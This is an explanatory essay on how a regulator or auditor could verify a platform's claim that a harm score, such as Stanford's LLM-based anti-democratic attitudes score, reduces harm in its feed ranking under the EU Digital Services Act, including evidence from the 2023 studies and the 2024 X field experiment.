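# Auditing a Learned Feed-Ranking Objective under the EU Digital Services Act

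## What the Digital Services Act requires of feed ranking, and what there is to verify

The *Digital Services Act* (European Parliament and Council, 2022), or DSA, regulates online platforms and search engines in the European Union. Its strictest duties apply to platforms that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated as very large online platforms (VLOPs). A VLOP must assess the harm its service may do, including to elections and public debate, and act to reduce it. An independent auditor checks every year whether it has done so.

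Much of the concern is about feeds, the streams of posts that users see when they open apps such as Instagram, TikTok or X. The software that selects and orders these posts is called a recommender system. Its engineers build it to maximise a quantity called the ranking objective. On most large platforms, this is mainly predicted engagement, meaning likes, replies, shares and time spent.

Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023), an essay by computer scientists, social scientists and a lawyer, argues for adding a society's values directly to the ranking objective. A societal objective function is a ranking objective built from a social-science measure of an effect on society, such as hostility between parties. In practice, a model gives each post a harm score, which measures how strongly the post expresses a defined harm, and the feed moves high-scoring posts down.

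Suppose a VLOP adopts such a model and reports to the Commission that its feed now does less damage to democracy. Someone would have to check that claim, and how far the DSA lets them do so depends on how the ranking is calculated and who can see the calculation.

### How a feed gets its order

X, formerly Twitter, published much of its ranking code in March 2023, which makes it a convenient example. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, set out the steps in that version. When a user opens the "For You" feed, the system gathers roughly 1,500 candidate posts, about half of them from accounts the user follows. A simple model thins the pool. A larger neural network then predicts, for each remaining post, how likely this particular user is to reply, repost, like, click through to the author's profile, watch the video or react badly. Finally the system multiplies each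 probability by a weight and adds up the results:

S = Σ wₖpₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of reaction k, and wₖ is the weight the platform assigns to that reaction. Posts appear in order of S. In 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. A hypothetical post with a 2% chance of a reply, a 5% chance of a repost and a 20% chance of a like would score 0.27 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.42, counting only those three reactions. Nearly two thirds of that score comes from the reply, even though it is the least likely of the three.

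Li and Gao distinguish predicting reactions from setting their weights. The predictions can be tested against data, but setting the weights is, in their words, "a judgment made by the platform", and no dataset can show that a reply is worth 27 likes. X has revised its own judgment, cutting the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0 in the weights it published in August 2026.

Other platforms rank posts in much the same way, but with more complicated formulas. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of academics and staff from seven large content-ranking platforms. It describes the core of a ranking algorithm as a weighted sum of engagement predictions, to which the full system often adds hundreds of further terms and adjustments. Some of those terms are quality metrics, which score a post for toxicity,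 spam or nudity and are the same for every viewer. Most platforms already give these scores substantial weight. A harm score would be another quality metric, so platforms could add it without changing how the ranking system works.

### Where a harm score enters

The simplest way to use a harm score is to subtract it:

R = E − λH

E is predicted engagement, H is the harm score from 0 to 1, λ (lambda) is the weight the platform gives to harm, and R is the number that determines the order. The following two example posts use invented values.

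| | E | H | R at λ = 0.1 | R at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.825 | 0.525 |
| Post B | 0.7 | 0.0625 | 0.694 | 0.669 |

Post A ranks first with the small weight, and post B ranks first with the larger one. The order flips where the two values of R are equal, at λ = (0.9 − 0.7) / (0.75 − 0.0625), or about 0.29. A platform that set λ at 0.1 could therefore truthfully announce that it ranks with a harm score, even though the score would not change the order of these two posts.

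The value of λ also means little without the rest of the formula. If engineers stretch the harm scale to run from 0 to 2, a λ of 0.25 has the same effect as 0.5 did before. Under X's lower reply weight, with the other two weights unchanged, the invented post above would score 0.25 instead of 0.42 for engagement, so the same harm penalty would remove a much larger share of its score. Anyone checking how a harm score is used therefore needs the whole formula, including its scales, as it stood on a particular day.

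Subtracting the harm score also means that high engagement can offset it. At λ = 0.5, a post with the maximum harm score and an E of 0.9 still scores 0.4, ahead of every harmless post with an E below 0.4. In Li and Gao's simulation of X's feed, changing the weights on different reactions did little to reduce the advantage of posts linking to low-credibility sources, and sometimes increased it. Holding a post back until the system expected it to draw enough replies and quotes did reduce that advantage. They were not testing a harm score, so the result does not carry over directly, but it is a reason not to assume that increasing a weight reduces a harm in proportion.

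### Three claims, and the evidence each one needs

A platform that says it has made its feed less harmful in this way is making three claims. Some can be true while others are false, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

The measurement claim is that the harm score measures the harm it names. To test it, someone has to take posts the model has not seen, ask people to label them under a written definition of the harm, and compare the labels with the scores. Stanford HAI's recipe for building these models includes such a test before the model is used in a feed. Agreement with the labellers is necessary but not enough, because a poor definition will lead the model and the labellers to agree on the wrong thing. The test also has to cover the languages and politics of the places where the feed runs, because accuracy on American posts about Democrats and Republicans does not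 establish accuracy on posts about a Polish or Portuguese election.

Suppose post A is a heated but fair complaint about a minister. Careful readers would give it a harm score of 0.05, but the model gives it 0.75. At λ = 0.5 the feed ranks post B first, as the platform said it would, and wrongly demotes post A.

The deployment claim is that the live feed uses the harm score with the stated weight. The best evidence is the code and settings in force on a given date, plus logs from real feed requests that list the candidate posts, their values of E and H, and the final order. A checker can use these to recompute the ranking. Published code is not enough, because a platform may run a different version or run the published one for only some users. Li and Gao had X's published code but still had to use a simulation, partly because they had no access to X's production logs.

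A behavioural audit is a test that infers, without such access, how a ranking system works from the feeds it serves to real or simulated accounts. In the example of the two posts, an observer who sees B above A and knows E and H for both can conclude that λ is above 0.29, provided that nothing else affected the order, but cannot tell whether it is 0.3 or 3. More pairs of posts would narrow the range. But an outsider does not know E, which the platform predicts separately for each user, and any of those hundreds of other terms may have moved the posts. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the visible posts are the ones that survived the ranking, so a harmful post among them probably had unusually high predicted engagement. The visible feed is therefore a poor guide to how harm and engagement relate among all the candidates.

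The effect claim is that using the harm score reduces the harm among users. Testing it requires a comparison, ideally an experiment that randomly assigns users to a feed with or without the harm score. It also requires a measure of harm other than the score itself, because once λ is large enough to reorder posts, the formula will tend to lower the average H near the top of the feed whether or not users experience less harm.

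Drawing on evidence from inside the platforms, Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes can alter how often users say they have had certain experiences, such as harassment, but seldom change attitudes, including polarisation, enough for a typical experiment to detect. This may be partly because the tests that decide whether a platform launches a feature usually run for only one or two weeks, though teams also keep some users on the old version for six to twelve months to measure longer-term effects. Facebook once removed several quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month those users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. The experiment measured activity, not harm, but the reversal is a reason to be cautious about relying on a two-week test. Experiments on viewers can also miss effects on authors,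 who may write fewer hostile posts once the ranking stops rewarding hostility, or may learn to phrase them so that the model does not detect them.

The effect claim can be true even if the measurement claim is false. For example, a score that responds to any mention of politics, hostile or not, might calm users by hiding politics from them. A regulator who checked only whether users were calmer would not find out that the platform had also suppressed political posts that were not hostile.

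Apart from the human labels and the logs, most of this evidence consists of model internals, meaning a ranking system's code, weights, training data, settings and experiment records, rather than the feeds it produces. The weights are the numbers a neural network learns in training. People choose the settings, which include the λ in the formula and the value X puts on a reply, and an engineer can adjust one in an afternoon without changing the model.

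### The duties, article by article

The DSA gives different people access to different information about feed ranking, and the table lists the relevant articles. "Regulators" means the Commission and the Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority in the country where the platform has its EU base.

| Article | Duty or power | Who performs it | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | Designate platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users as VLOPs | Commission | Everyone |
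| 27 | State the main parameters of the recommender system, and the reasons for their relative importance, in the terms and conditions | Platform (this applies to smaller platforms too) | Everyone |
| 34 | Assess systemic risks every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them | VLOP | Regulators in full; the public in a version that may have cuts |
| 35 | Put in place reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks | VLOP | As for Article 34 |
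| 37 | Audit the VLOP's compliance at least once a year | Independent auditor, at the VLOP's expense | As for Article 34 |
| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling | VLOP | Users |
| 40 | Give regulators data and explain how algorithms work and how the platform tests them; give data to vetted researchers | VLOP | Regulators; researchers, who must publish their results |
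| 42 | Send regulators the risk, mitigation and audit reports, and publish them within three months of receiving the audit report | VLOP | As for Article 34 |
| 69 | Inspect premises, copy records and demand explanations of algorithms | Commission | Commission and the experts it appoints |
| 72 | Order access to databases and algorithms, and appoint outside experts | Commission | Commission and those experts |
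| 74 | Fine a VLOP up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover | Commission | Everyone |

The systemic risks in Articles 34 and 35 are the kinds of harm that Article 34 lists, including the spread of illegal content, negative effects on fundamental rights, and negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes". Hostility between parties would most naturally belong in the last of these. Article 38 uses the definition of profiling in the EU's data protection regulation, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person. A harm score rates a post rather than its reader, so a platform could in principle keep H in its non-profiling feed while dropping the personal predictions behind E.

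The list of services under these rules is still growing. Xinhua's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements* (2026) reported a total of 28, including search engines, at the end of August. Reddit and Roblox are the newest VLOPs, and the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives them until January 2027 to comply.

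Members of the public get the least information. Article 27 entitles them to the "main parameters" of a recommender system, but Verfassungsblog's *Action Recommended* (2023) points out that this may amount to little, because the Act leaves unclear which parameters count as main. A platform could satisfy a lenient reader by stating that it considers "the quality of posts", without mentioning a harm score or λ. The Act also treats lowering a post's visibility as a form of content moderation, so platforms must describe their demotion policies and generally tell users when they demote their posts. It is not obvious how these rules would apply to a harm score, because a penalty of λH applies to every post with a score above zero, and there is no natural point at which a slightly lower rank becomes a demotion that the author should be told about.

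Auditors and regulators can see far more. Auditors have a right to all relevant data, but they assess whether the VLOP complied with its obligations, not whether a model is accurate. The Commission has the broadest access, including to the code and databases.

The Commission can also fine platforms that break the Act. A case usually moves from requests for information to a formal investigation, preliminary findings and a final decision that may carry a fine, unless the platform first settles by accepting binding commitments (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The largest fine by July 2026 was €550 million, against the online marketplace AliExpress for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products (Stan, 2026, *AliExpress fine*). Misleading the Commission in reply to a request for information is a separate offence, with a fine of up to 1% of income or turnover. This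 smaller penalty may matter more for the deployment claim, because it applies directly to a false account of how the feed works.

### A harm score as the platform's own measure

The DSA does not prescribe a ranking objective, whether for or against engagement, and does not require platforms to score posts. The closest it comes is Article 35(1)(d), which lists "testing and adapting" recommender systems among many measures that a platform's response to its risks "may include". A VLOP concerned about its effect on elections could adopt a harm score, but it could also label posts, hire more moderators or change its advertising rules.

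Under the Digital Services Act, a harm score would be a mitigation measure chosen by the platform. The platform would decide which harm to score, how to define it, which model to use and how large to make λ. Regulators would then assess whether the result was reasonable, proportionate and effective, with particular regard to fundamental rights. Article 34 lists freedom of expression among the rights at risk, and most of the posts that a harm score demotes would be legal and within the platform's own rules. A badly measured score could reduce one systemic risk while increasing the risk to freedom of expression.

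The Commission has some influence over the choice. It can issue guidelines recommending particular measures. When it reaches preliminary findings, it must explain what it thinks the platform should do, and after a final decision it can reject an action plan it considers too weak. It has begun to use these powers on feed ranking itself. In a press release of 6 November 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, it faulted the feed for recommending ever more of the same content, including videos about sadness or body image. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that the Commission relied on both Article 34 and Article 35, finding that TikTok had neither assessed the risk adequately nor done enough about it. These findings are preliminary, and TikTok may still answer them.

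Article 35 requires mitigation measures to be "effective", which gives the effect claim a legal basis, and at least one case suggests that the Commission intends to enforce that requirement. After fining the marketplace Temu €200 million, the Commission accepted an action plan from the company. *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Temu must use "reliable metrics" to measure whether its steps reduce the risk of illegal content, and must examine whether its recommender systems help to spread illegal goods. Damage to civic discourse is harder to measure than illegal goods, which can at least be counted, because it has no agreed unit. A platform that offered a harm score as its remedy might well offer the same score as proof that the remedy worked.

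## The Stanford model that scores posts for anti-democratic attitudes

The democratic attitude model, developed at Stanford University, is a well-documented harm score of this kind. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), Jia, Lam and colleagues turned a political science measure of anti-democratic attitudes into instructions for a large language model (LLM) and used the resulting scores to reorder a feed of political posts. They then tested whether people who read the reordered feed felt less hostile to the opposing party.

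No platform appears to use the Stanford model. Neither the original paper nor Stanford HAI's own article about the project, *Building a Social Media Algorithm That Actually Promotes Societal Values* (2024), names one. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) later tested a version of the score on live X feeds, but through a browser extension, outside the company's ranking system. The model is still a useful test case because its developers published their prompts and error figures, so an outsider can examine the measurement claim in detail.

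### From survey questions to a score

The starting point was a study by Voelkel and colleagues, who tested 25 ways of improving Americans' democratic attitudes on 32,059 people. They measured eight variables:

- partisan animosity, or dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices, such as closing polling stations in areas that favour the other party
- support for partisan violence, including threats and harassment
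- support for undemocratic candidates, or willingness to back them when they belong to one's own party
- opposition to bipartisanship, or resistance to working with the other party
- social distrust, or distrust of people in general
- social distance, or reluctance to have personal contact with the other party's supporters
- biased evaluation of politicised facts, or scepticism about facts that favour the other side

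All eight variables are attitudes that people report in a survey. To apply them to posts, Jia and colleagues wrote a codebook, a set of rules for rating a text. A post gets 1 on a variable for no sign of the attitude, 2 for some sign and 3 for a strong sign, so the eight ratings total between 8 and 24. The rating depends on whether the post contains certain factors, such as partisan name-calling. The researchers added one factor, "emotion or exaggeration", while drafting the codebook rather than taking it from the political science research, and it appears in the rules for all eight variables.

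The two researchers who wrote the codebook then rated 405 political posts that had appeared on public Facebook pages in January 2023. Their totals agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's α of .895, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For single variables, α ranged from .697 for partisan violence to .889 for partisan animosity. Two people who know the rules well can therefore apply them consistently, but this test doesn't establish whether outsiders would read the rules the same way or whether the rules capture hostility to democracy.

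In the last step, the researchers turned the rules into eight prompts for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Each prompt defines one variable and gives its factors and the method for converting them into a rating. The researchers refined the wording on 205 of the posts and kept the other 200 for testing.

### One post, three wordings

Three versions of an invented post show how the rules work. The calm version reads, "The Conservative health minister closed our maternity ward on Friday. The minister should reopen it." The angry version adds "I am absolutely furious!" The insulting version keeps that sentence and adds "Conservative crooks!" In the table, "emotion" stands for "emotion or exaggeration", and the closure counts here as an event that damages a community.

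| Variable | Factors in the rule | Calm | Angry | Insulting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Name-calling; emotion | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Undemocratic practices | Support for them; name-calling; emotion | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Partisan violence | Support for it; name-calling; emotion | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Undemocratic candidates | Support for them; name-calling; emotion | 1 | 1* | 1* |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | Name-calling or terms that reduce trust; emotion | 1 | 2 | 3 |
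| Social distrust | Name-calling or terms that reduce trust; emotion | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Social distance | Terms that increase distrust or hate; emotion; an event that damages communities | 1* | 1* | 3 |
| Biased evaluation of facts | One-sided facts or a stance on a controversial issue; emotion | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **9** | **15** | **20** |

The asterisks mark combinations of factors that no rule covers, and each counts as 1 in this example. Subtracting 8 from the total and dividing by 16 gives a harm score H between 0 and 1. The calm version gets 0.0625, the value for post B in the earlier ranking example, and the insulting version gets 0.75, the value for post A.

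None of the three versions attacks elections, courts or anyone's right to hold office, yet one angry sentence adds six points and an insult adds five more. The angry complaint about a hospital scores 15, more than a calm post would for saying, "If we lose this election, our party should not accept the result." The rule for undemocratic practices has no rating for a post that supports them without insults or emotion. Even if a rater gave the calm post the maximum of 3 on that variable and 2 for taking a stance on a controversial issue, its total would be only 11 with the other ratings at 1. These scores follow the rules GPT-4 received, but GPT-4 may not apply them exactly, so its own ratings could differ.

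Jia and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that anger can be an appropriate response to injustice and that protest is a critical part of politics, and they recommend balancing several values instead of relying on one. They also expect others to refine the codebook, and say their work does not depend on the exact version. This is a fair defence of the method, and a platform could easily delete the emotion factor. But doing so would create a new score, so the platform would have to repeat the tests that follow.

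### How closely GPT-4 matched the human ratings

The widely quoted agreement figure comes from the 200 held-out posts, on which Jia and colleagues report a rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) of .754 between GPT-4's totals and the human totals. A ρ of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 no relationship. The α was .778, and GPT-4's total was off by 1.2 points on average. That error is more significant than it looks on a 16-point range, because the human raters gave a 1 in 79.2% of cases, so the average post had fewer than two ratings above 1.

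Agreement varied much more across the variables. It was good for partisan animosity (α = .806) and partisan violence (.730), weak for undemocratic candidates (.321), and slightly worse than chance for undemocratic practices (−.093). The human raters gave 99% of the test posts a rating of 1 on each of the last two variables, leaving about two posts per variable with anything to detect. On undemocratic practices, GPT-4 disagreed with them on 55 of the 200 posts and must have given the higher rating in nearly all of them. It may have applied the emotion rule more literally than they did, although the same rule caused much less trouble for partisan violence.

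The authors reply that these two variables were too rare to contribute much to the total, and the overall correlation supports this. But the two variables matter to an auditor because they are the closest to what most people would understand by "anti-democratic". A test with two positive examples cannot show whether the model recognises a post that supports rigging an election.

### What the reordered feeds changed

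Before using GPT-4, the researchers tested whether feeds built from the human ratings had any effect. For Study 1, in March 2023, they recruited 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans online and randomly assigned each to one of seven conditions. Six groups read 60 political posts on a mock site called PolitiFeed, and the seventh saw no feed. All participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 to 100. In the table, a higher number means more animosity, and d is the reduction relative to the engagement feed, in standard deviations.

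| Feed | Mean animosity | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by engagement | 78.7 | – | – |
| Alternating liberal and conservative sources | 77.5 | .06 | .65 |
| Engagement, with warnings over anti-democratic posts | 75.0 | .18 | .10 |
| Engagement, with anti-democratic posts replaced | 74.4 | .20 | .04 |
| Chronological | 73.6 | .23 | .02 |
| Anti-democratic posts ranked last | 73.3 | .25 | .02 |
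| No feed | 70.1 | .40 | <.001 |

Downranking beat the engagement feed by about five points out of 100. It did not beat the chronological feed, which uses no harm score and is an obvious way to offer the non-profiling feed that the DSA requires. The authors acknowledge this and suggest that engagement ranking may be the main problem, and that their score is for platforms that want to keep a curated feed.

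The seven conditions form 21 possible pairs, so a few are likely to differ by chance. Jia and colleagues say they corrected for this, but the p-values they report for Study 1 match the uncorrected ones. The downranking effect of 4.97 points, for example, is 2.36 times its standard error, which gives p = .02 before any correction. A standard (Bonferroni) correction for all 21 pairs would require a p below about .0024, and neither the downranking effect nor the replacement effect would meet that threshold.

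Study 3 is better evidence. In June 2023 the researchers gave 558 new participants one of three feeds: the engagement feed, a feed that downranked posts using human ratings, or one that did so using GPT-4's ratings. Average animosity was 74.8, 69.0 and 69.3 respectively. The GPT-4 feed reduced animosity by d = .25 (p = .036 after correction), nearly as much as the human-rated feed. The study had no chronological feed, so it can't show whether the GPT-4 feed would have reduced animosity more than a chronological one.

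In Study 1, none of the feeds affected support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election, and the researchers did not test this again in Study 3. In an exploratory analysis, the effects on animosity came mainly from weak partisans.

Engagement did not fall on the available measures. Participants spent about as long on the downranked feed as on the engagement feed, and Democrats were more satisfied with it. But the researchers had asked everyone to read 60 posts, so time spent is weak evidence of how often users would return to a real app.

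Participants also did not see downranking or replacement as a threat to free speech. They rated the feed with warnings between .57 and .77 standard deviations higher on perceived threat than the other feeds. Readers can see a warning but not that a post has moved down, so these ratings are much better evidence of how a platform can avoid complaints than of whether downranking restricts expression.

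Large experiments on Facebook during the 2020 US election found that changing the feed had little effect on this kind of hostility. Jia and colleagues answer that they measured immediate reactions rather than long-held attitudes, studied partisans rather than Facebook users in general, and tested a much stronger intervention, since every post in their feed was political. These points are reasonable, but they also mean that a platform should expect a smaller effect in an ordinary feed. The downranking feed also sorted posts by the harm score alone, which is like making λ in the earlier formula, R = E − λH, so large that engagement no longer matters, and no company is likely to do that.

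### What the total measures

The live-feed version of the score drops the factors. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper and faster model, receives the definition of each variable and answers yes or no to whether a post expresses it. A post counts as anti-democratic if at least four of the eight answers are yes. This removes the explicit reward for emotion and the combinations that no rule covered. It also makes the score a different instrument, since the model, scale and cut-off have all changed. Piccardi and colleagues still cite the earlier study for its agreement with human judgement.

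They also analysed which variables occur together in posts from participants' feeds, and found three groups. The first contains undemocratic practices, violence and undemocratic candidates. The second contains only opposition to bipartisanship. The third contains partisan animosity, social distrust, social distance and biased evaluation of facts. The cut-off is four variables, so a post with all four from the third group can count as anti-democratic without any support for violence, undemocratic practices or undemocratic candidates. The third group also includes the three most common variables in the political posts that participants saw.

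This and the near-absence of undemocratic practices and candidates in the Facebook sample suggest that both versions mostly measure hostility between parties. That hostility may well be worth reducing, and it fits the DSA's category of negative effects on civic discourse. But a platform would mislead the Commission about what the score detects if it said it was demoting "anti-democratic" posts.

### Other parties and other languages

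The eight variables are based on a two-party system. Several of their definitions refer to opposing partisans, bipartisanship or a voter's own party, and in most of Europe it is not clear who the opponents are. A Swedish voter, for example, may support one party, accept two others as coalition partners and detest a fourth. *Affective Polarization Amongst Swedish Politicians* (2025) notes that the intensity of partisan hostility varies between political systems, and that Sweden's system, with proportional representation and many parties, differs significantly from the American one.

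Opposition to bipartisanship is the hardest variable to adapt to Europe. In several European countries, mainstream parties refuse to govern with a far-right party, and many of their supporters see the refusal as a defence of democracy. A post calling for such a refusal should score high under the variable's definition, which is resistance to working with another party, but it scores 1 under the rating factors if it is calm. Other variables are easier to adapt, because threatening opponents or attacking the independence of judges means much the same in Europe as in the United States. A European version could keep those variables and rewrite the rest for each country.

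It would then need testing in each of the EU's 24 official languages. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) cites earlier work in which LLMs labelled political text about as accurately as people in several languages, so language may be a smaller obstacle than defining the harm. But testing for rare harms requires large samples. If 1% of political posts support undemocratic practices, a random sample needs about 5,000 posts to include 50 of them, or 120,000 across 24 languages. An auditor could use fewer posts by searching for likely examples, but would then have to correct the error rates because the sample was no longer random.

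Vallejo Vera and Driggers also tested directly whether models treat parties alike. They gave four LLMs 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos, first with no party named and then with each of four party names. The models had to label each statement as positive, negative or neutral about immigration. Adding the Greens' name made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely, and adding the far-right Freedom Party's name made a "negative" label 17.2 points more likely. In the original experiment, only those two parties' names affected human coders' labels. The names of the centre-left and centre-right parties also affected the models' labels, and party names generally had a larger effect on the models than on people.

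In that task, a party's name is at least relevant to what an ambiguous sentence means. A hostility score with the same tendency would demote identical insults by different amounts depending on who wrote them. An auditor can easily check for this by swapping the party names in a set of posts and rescoring them. Each point of difference in the total would change H by 0.0625.

Deleting the names might not solve the problem. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, found a direction in the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, that separates tweets by Republican and Democratic members of Congress. The direction ranks a random tweet from one party above a random tweet from the other about 94.5% of the time. Strengthening or removing it changed what the model wrote. Tam did not test ratings of hostility, but the result shows that a model's internal states can contain considerable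 information about an author's party.

There is ample evidence that LLMs lean politically when asked for their views. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used the Wahl-O-Mat, a German quiz that matches voters to parties, and found a lean towards left-wing parties that was strongest in the larger models and varied with the language of the questions. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) compares models' predicted votes with those of real parties, a method that can be used to screen models across countries. Neither test shows that a model rates posts unfairly, because a model could favour one party's policies and still recognise an insult from either side. But the findings are a reason to test the ratings directly.

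Such a test needs a standard of fairness. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that "political bias" has no clear meaning because political neutrality has none. In the live-feed study, the score flagged 34.25% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds and 28.54% of those in Democrats'. This gap could reflect bias or a difference in the posts themselves. If one party's politicians insult their opponents more often, a score with equal error rates across parties will demote their posts more often. Demoting all parties equally would then require treating the same insult differently depending on the poster's party. Comparing error rates against human labels seems the better standard for a harm score, provided that the labellers do not all share the same politics.

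### When the underlying model changes

OpenAI shut down gpt-4-0314, the model version that the researchers validated, on 26 March 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. The company recommended GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 as a replacement, but the original GPT-5 version is due to be shut down on 11 December 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model used in the live-feed version, had a shutdown date of 23 October. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for most models, so a score could pass one yearly audit and the model behind it could be shut down before the next.

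A newer model will generally understand posts better, but it won't necessarily score them better. When Jia and colleagues ran the same prompts on GPT-3.5, its total scores matched the human totals as well as GPT-4's did (ρ = .759). On individual attitudes, however, agreement with the human ratings differed considerably. For partisan violence it was .356 with GPT-3.5 and .730 with GPT-4, while for biased evaluation of facts it was .737 with GPT-3.5 and .507 with GPT-4. A platform that checked only the total would have concluded that the two models were interchangeable.

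Later research suggests that this is a common problem. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) cites a comparison across 14 published studies in which LLMs agreed with each other only moderately (α between .16 and .69), and changing the model sometimes changed whether a result was statistically significant. Models may also err in different directions. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) warns that a lenient model can make a platform's content look safer than it is, while one that favours neutral labels can make public opinion look less polarised. If a platform replaced a strict model with a lenient one, its average harm score would fall even if the feed had not changed.

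*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such errors lead to false conclusions. The study repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the best models tested, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong, more often because the labels hid a real effect than because they created a false one. More capable models did better, but high accuracy did not guarantee correct conclusions. Those models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the rate may well be lower today.

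The results on deliberate manipulation matter more for an audit. By choosing among the models and a handful of rephrased prompts, a researcher could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no effect existed. A company that wanted to report a fall in harm could choose its model and prompt the same way. An auditor would therefore need to see every combination the company tried, and preferably a record showing that the company settled on one before looking at the results.

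The simplest protection against losing access to a model is for the platform to store its own. It could use an open-weight model or, as Jia and colleagues suggest, train a smaller model on the LLM's ratings. It could then rerun last year's model on last year's posts, and compare old and new models on the same human-labelled sample before switching.

### What an auditor would need to repeat the validation

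Much of what an auditor would want from a platform is already public for the Stanford model.

| Item | Why it matters | In the Stanford study |
|---|---|---|
| Codebook | Shows whether the rules match the harm named | Factors and ratings published |
| Prompts | Small changes can alter the ratings | Published in full |
| Model version and settings | Needed to reproduce the scores | Published, but OpenAI has withdrawn the model |
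| Labelled posts, with each rater's ratings | Allow a fresh calculation of the errors | 405 posts, two raters |
| Thresholds and weights | Determine what a given score does to a post | Downranking sorted by the score alone |
| Error rates by language and party | Show who bears the mistakes | Agreement reported for the 200 test posts as a whole |

The labelled posts are the most valuable item because an auditor can use them to test any model or prompt. They should come from the platform's own feed in recent months and be labelled by people who did not write the codebook.

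An auditor needs more than one successful run, because LLM ratings vary. Jia and colleagues ran GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that adds some randomness, so the same post could get a different total the second time. An auditor could use the protocol proposed in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), which scores the same texts repeatedly with one model and prompt, then with several prompts, then with several models, and measures the agreement at each stage. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) recommends taking a majority vote across differently worded prompts, at roughly ten times the cost. With eight variables, that would mean about 80 ratings per post, which is affordable for an audit sample but probably not for every post in a live feed. If the platform uses a cheaper version in its feed, the auditor has to test that version too.

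## The 2024 field experiment that reordered feeds on X

In the summer of 2024, several of the researchers behind the Stanford model tested the simplified version of their score on people's existing X feeds. Piccardi and colleagues paid American users to install a browser extension that reordered posts before they appeared on screen. X had no part in the study. The final version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, appeared in *Science* in November 2025.

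### Reordering a feed from the browser

When someone opens the "For You" feed in a browser, X's server sends a batch of about 35 posts, five of them ads. The extension intercepts the batch before the page displays it and passes it to the researchers' own server. There, a small language model picks out the political posts, and GPT-3.5 flags those with at least four of the eight factors. The server then reorders the batch and returns it to the browser. This adds about three seconds when the feed first loads. Participants with unaltered feeds had the same delay, so the delay didn't reveal who was receiving the treatment.

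In the first of two experiments, the server moved each flagged post down by its position times its score times ten. A post in third place that showed five factors would drop 150 places. The median participant viewed 94 posts a day, so most people would never have reached it, and in practice the demotion came close to removal. Jia told Northeastern University, "We didn't remove anything," citing concerns about censorship.

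The researchers could not see E, the engagement that X predicted for each user, so they applied their penalty to a post's place in X's order instead of using the λH penalty from the earlier formula. The results therefore don't correspond to any particular λ, and a platform that gave its harm score a modest weight could not cite them as an estimate of that weight's effect.

The second experiment increased exposure to hostile posts. The researchers could not search all of X, so they built a pool from posts that X had recommended in the previous 24 hours to other participants with the same political leaning. The server chose posts at random from the 100 highest-scoring ones in the pool and inserted them at random positions.

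### Ten days in an election summer

The team recruited participants through two online survey companies between 7 July and 14 August 2024, a period that included the attempted assassination of Donald Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race. Participants had to be adults in the United States who identified as Democrats or Republicans, and at least 5% of the posts in their feeds had to be political. The team randomly assigned each participant to one of the two experiments, and then to its treatment or control group.

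The extension only recorded what participants saw for the first three days, then also altered the treatment groups' feeds for the next seven. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm) before the experiment and the day after it ended. They also used sliders inside the feed to answer occasional questions about their emotions and the other party. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, which limited their freedom to choose a favourable result.

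Of the 1,662 people who qualified and completed the first survey, 1,256 finished the study, 727 in the reduced-exposure experiment and 529 in the other. Treatment and control groups lost people at similar rates. Participants knew that the extension would alter their feeds but not in which direction, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. Afterwards, 74.2% said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few probably gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

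The table compares each treatment group with its own control group. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals from the November 2024 preprint. The *Science* version has the same 1,256 participants and also reports a shift of about two points.

| Outcome | Reduced exposure | Increased exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
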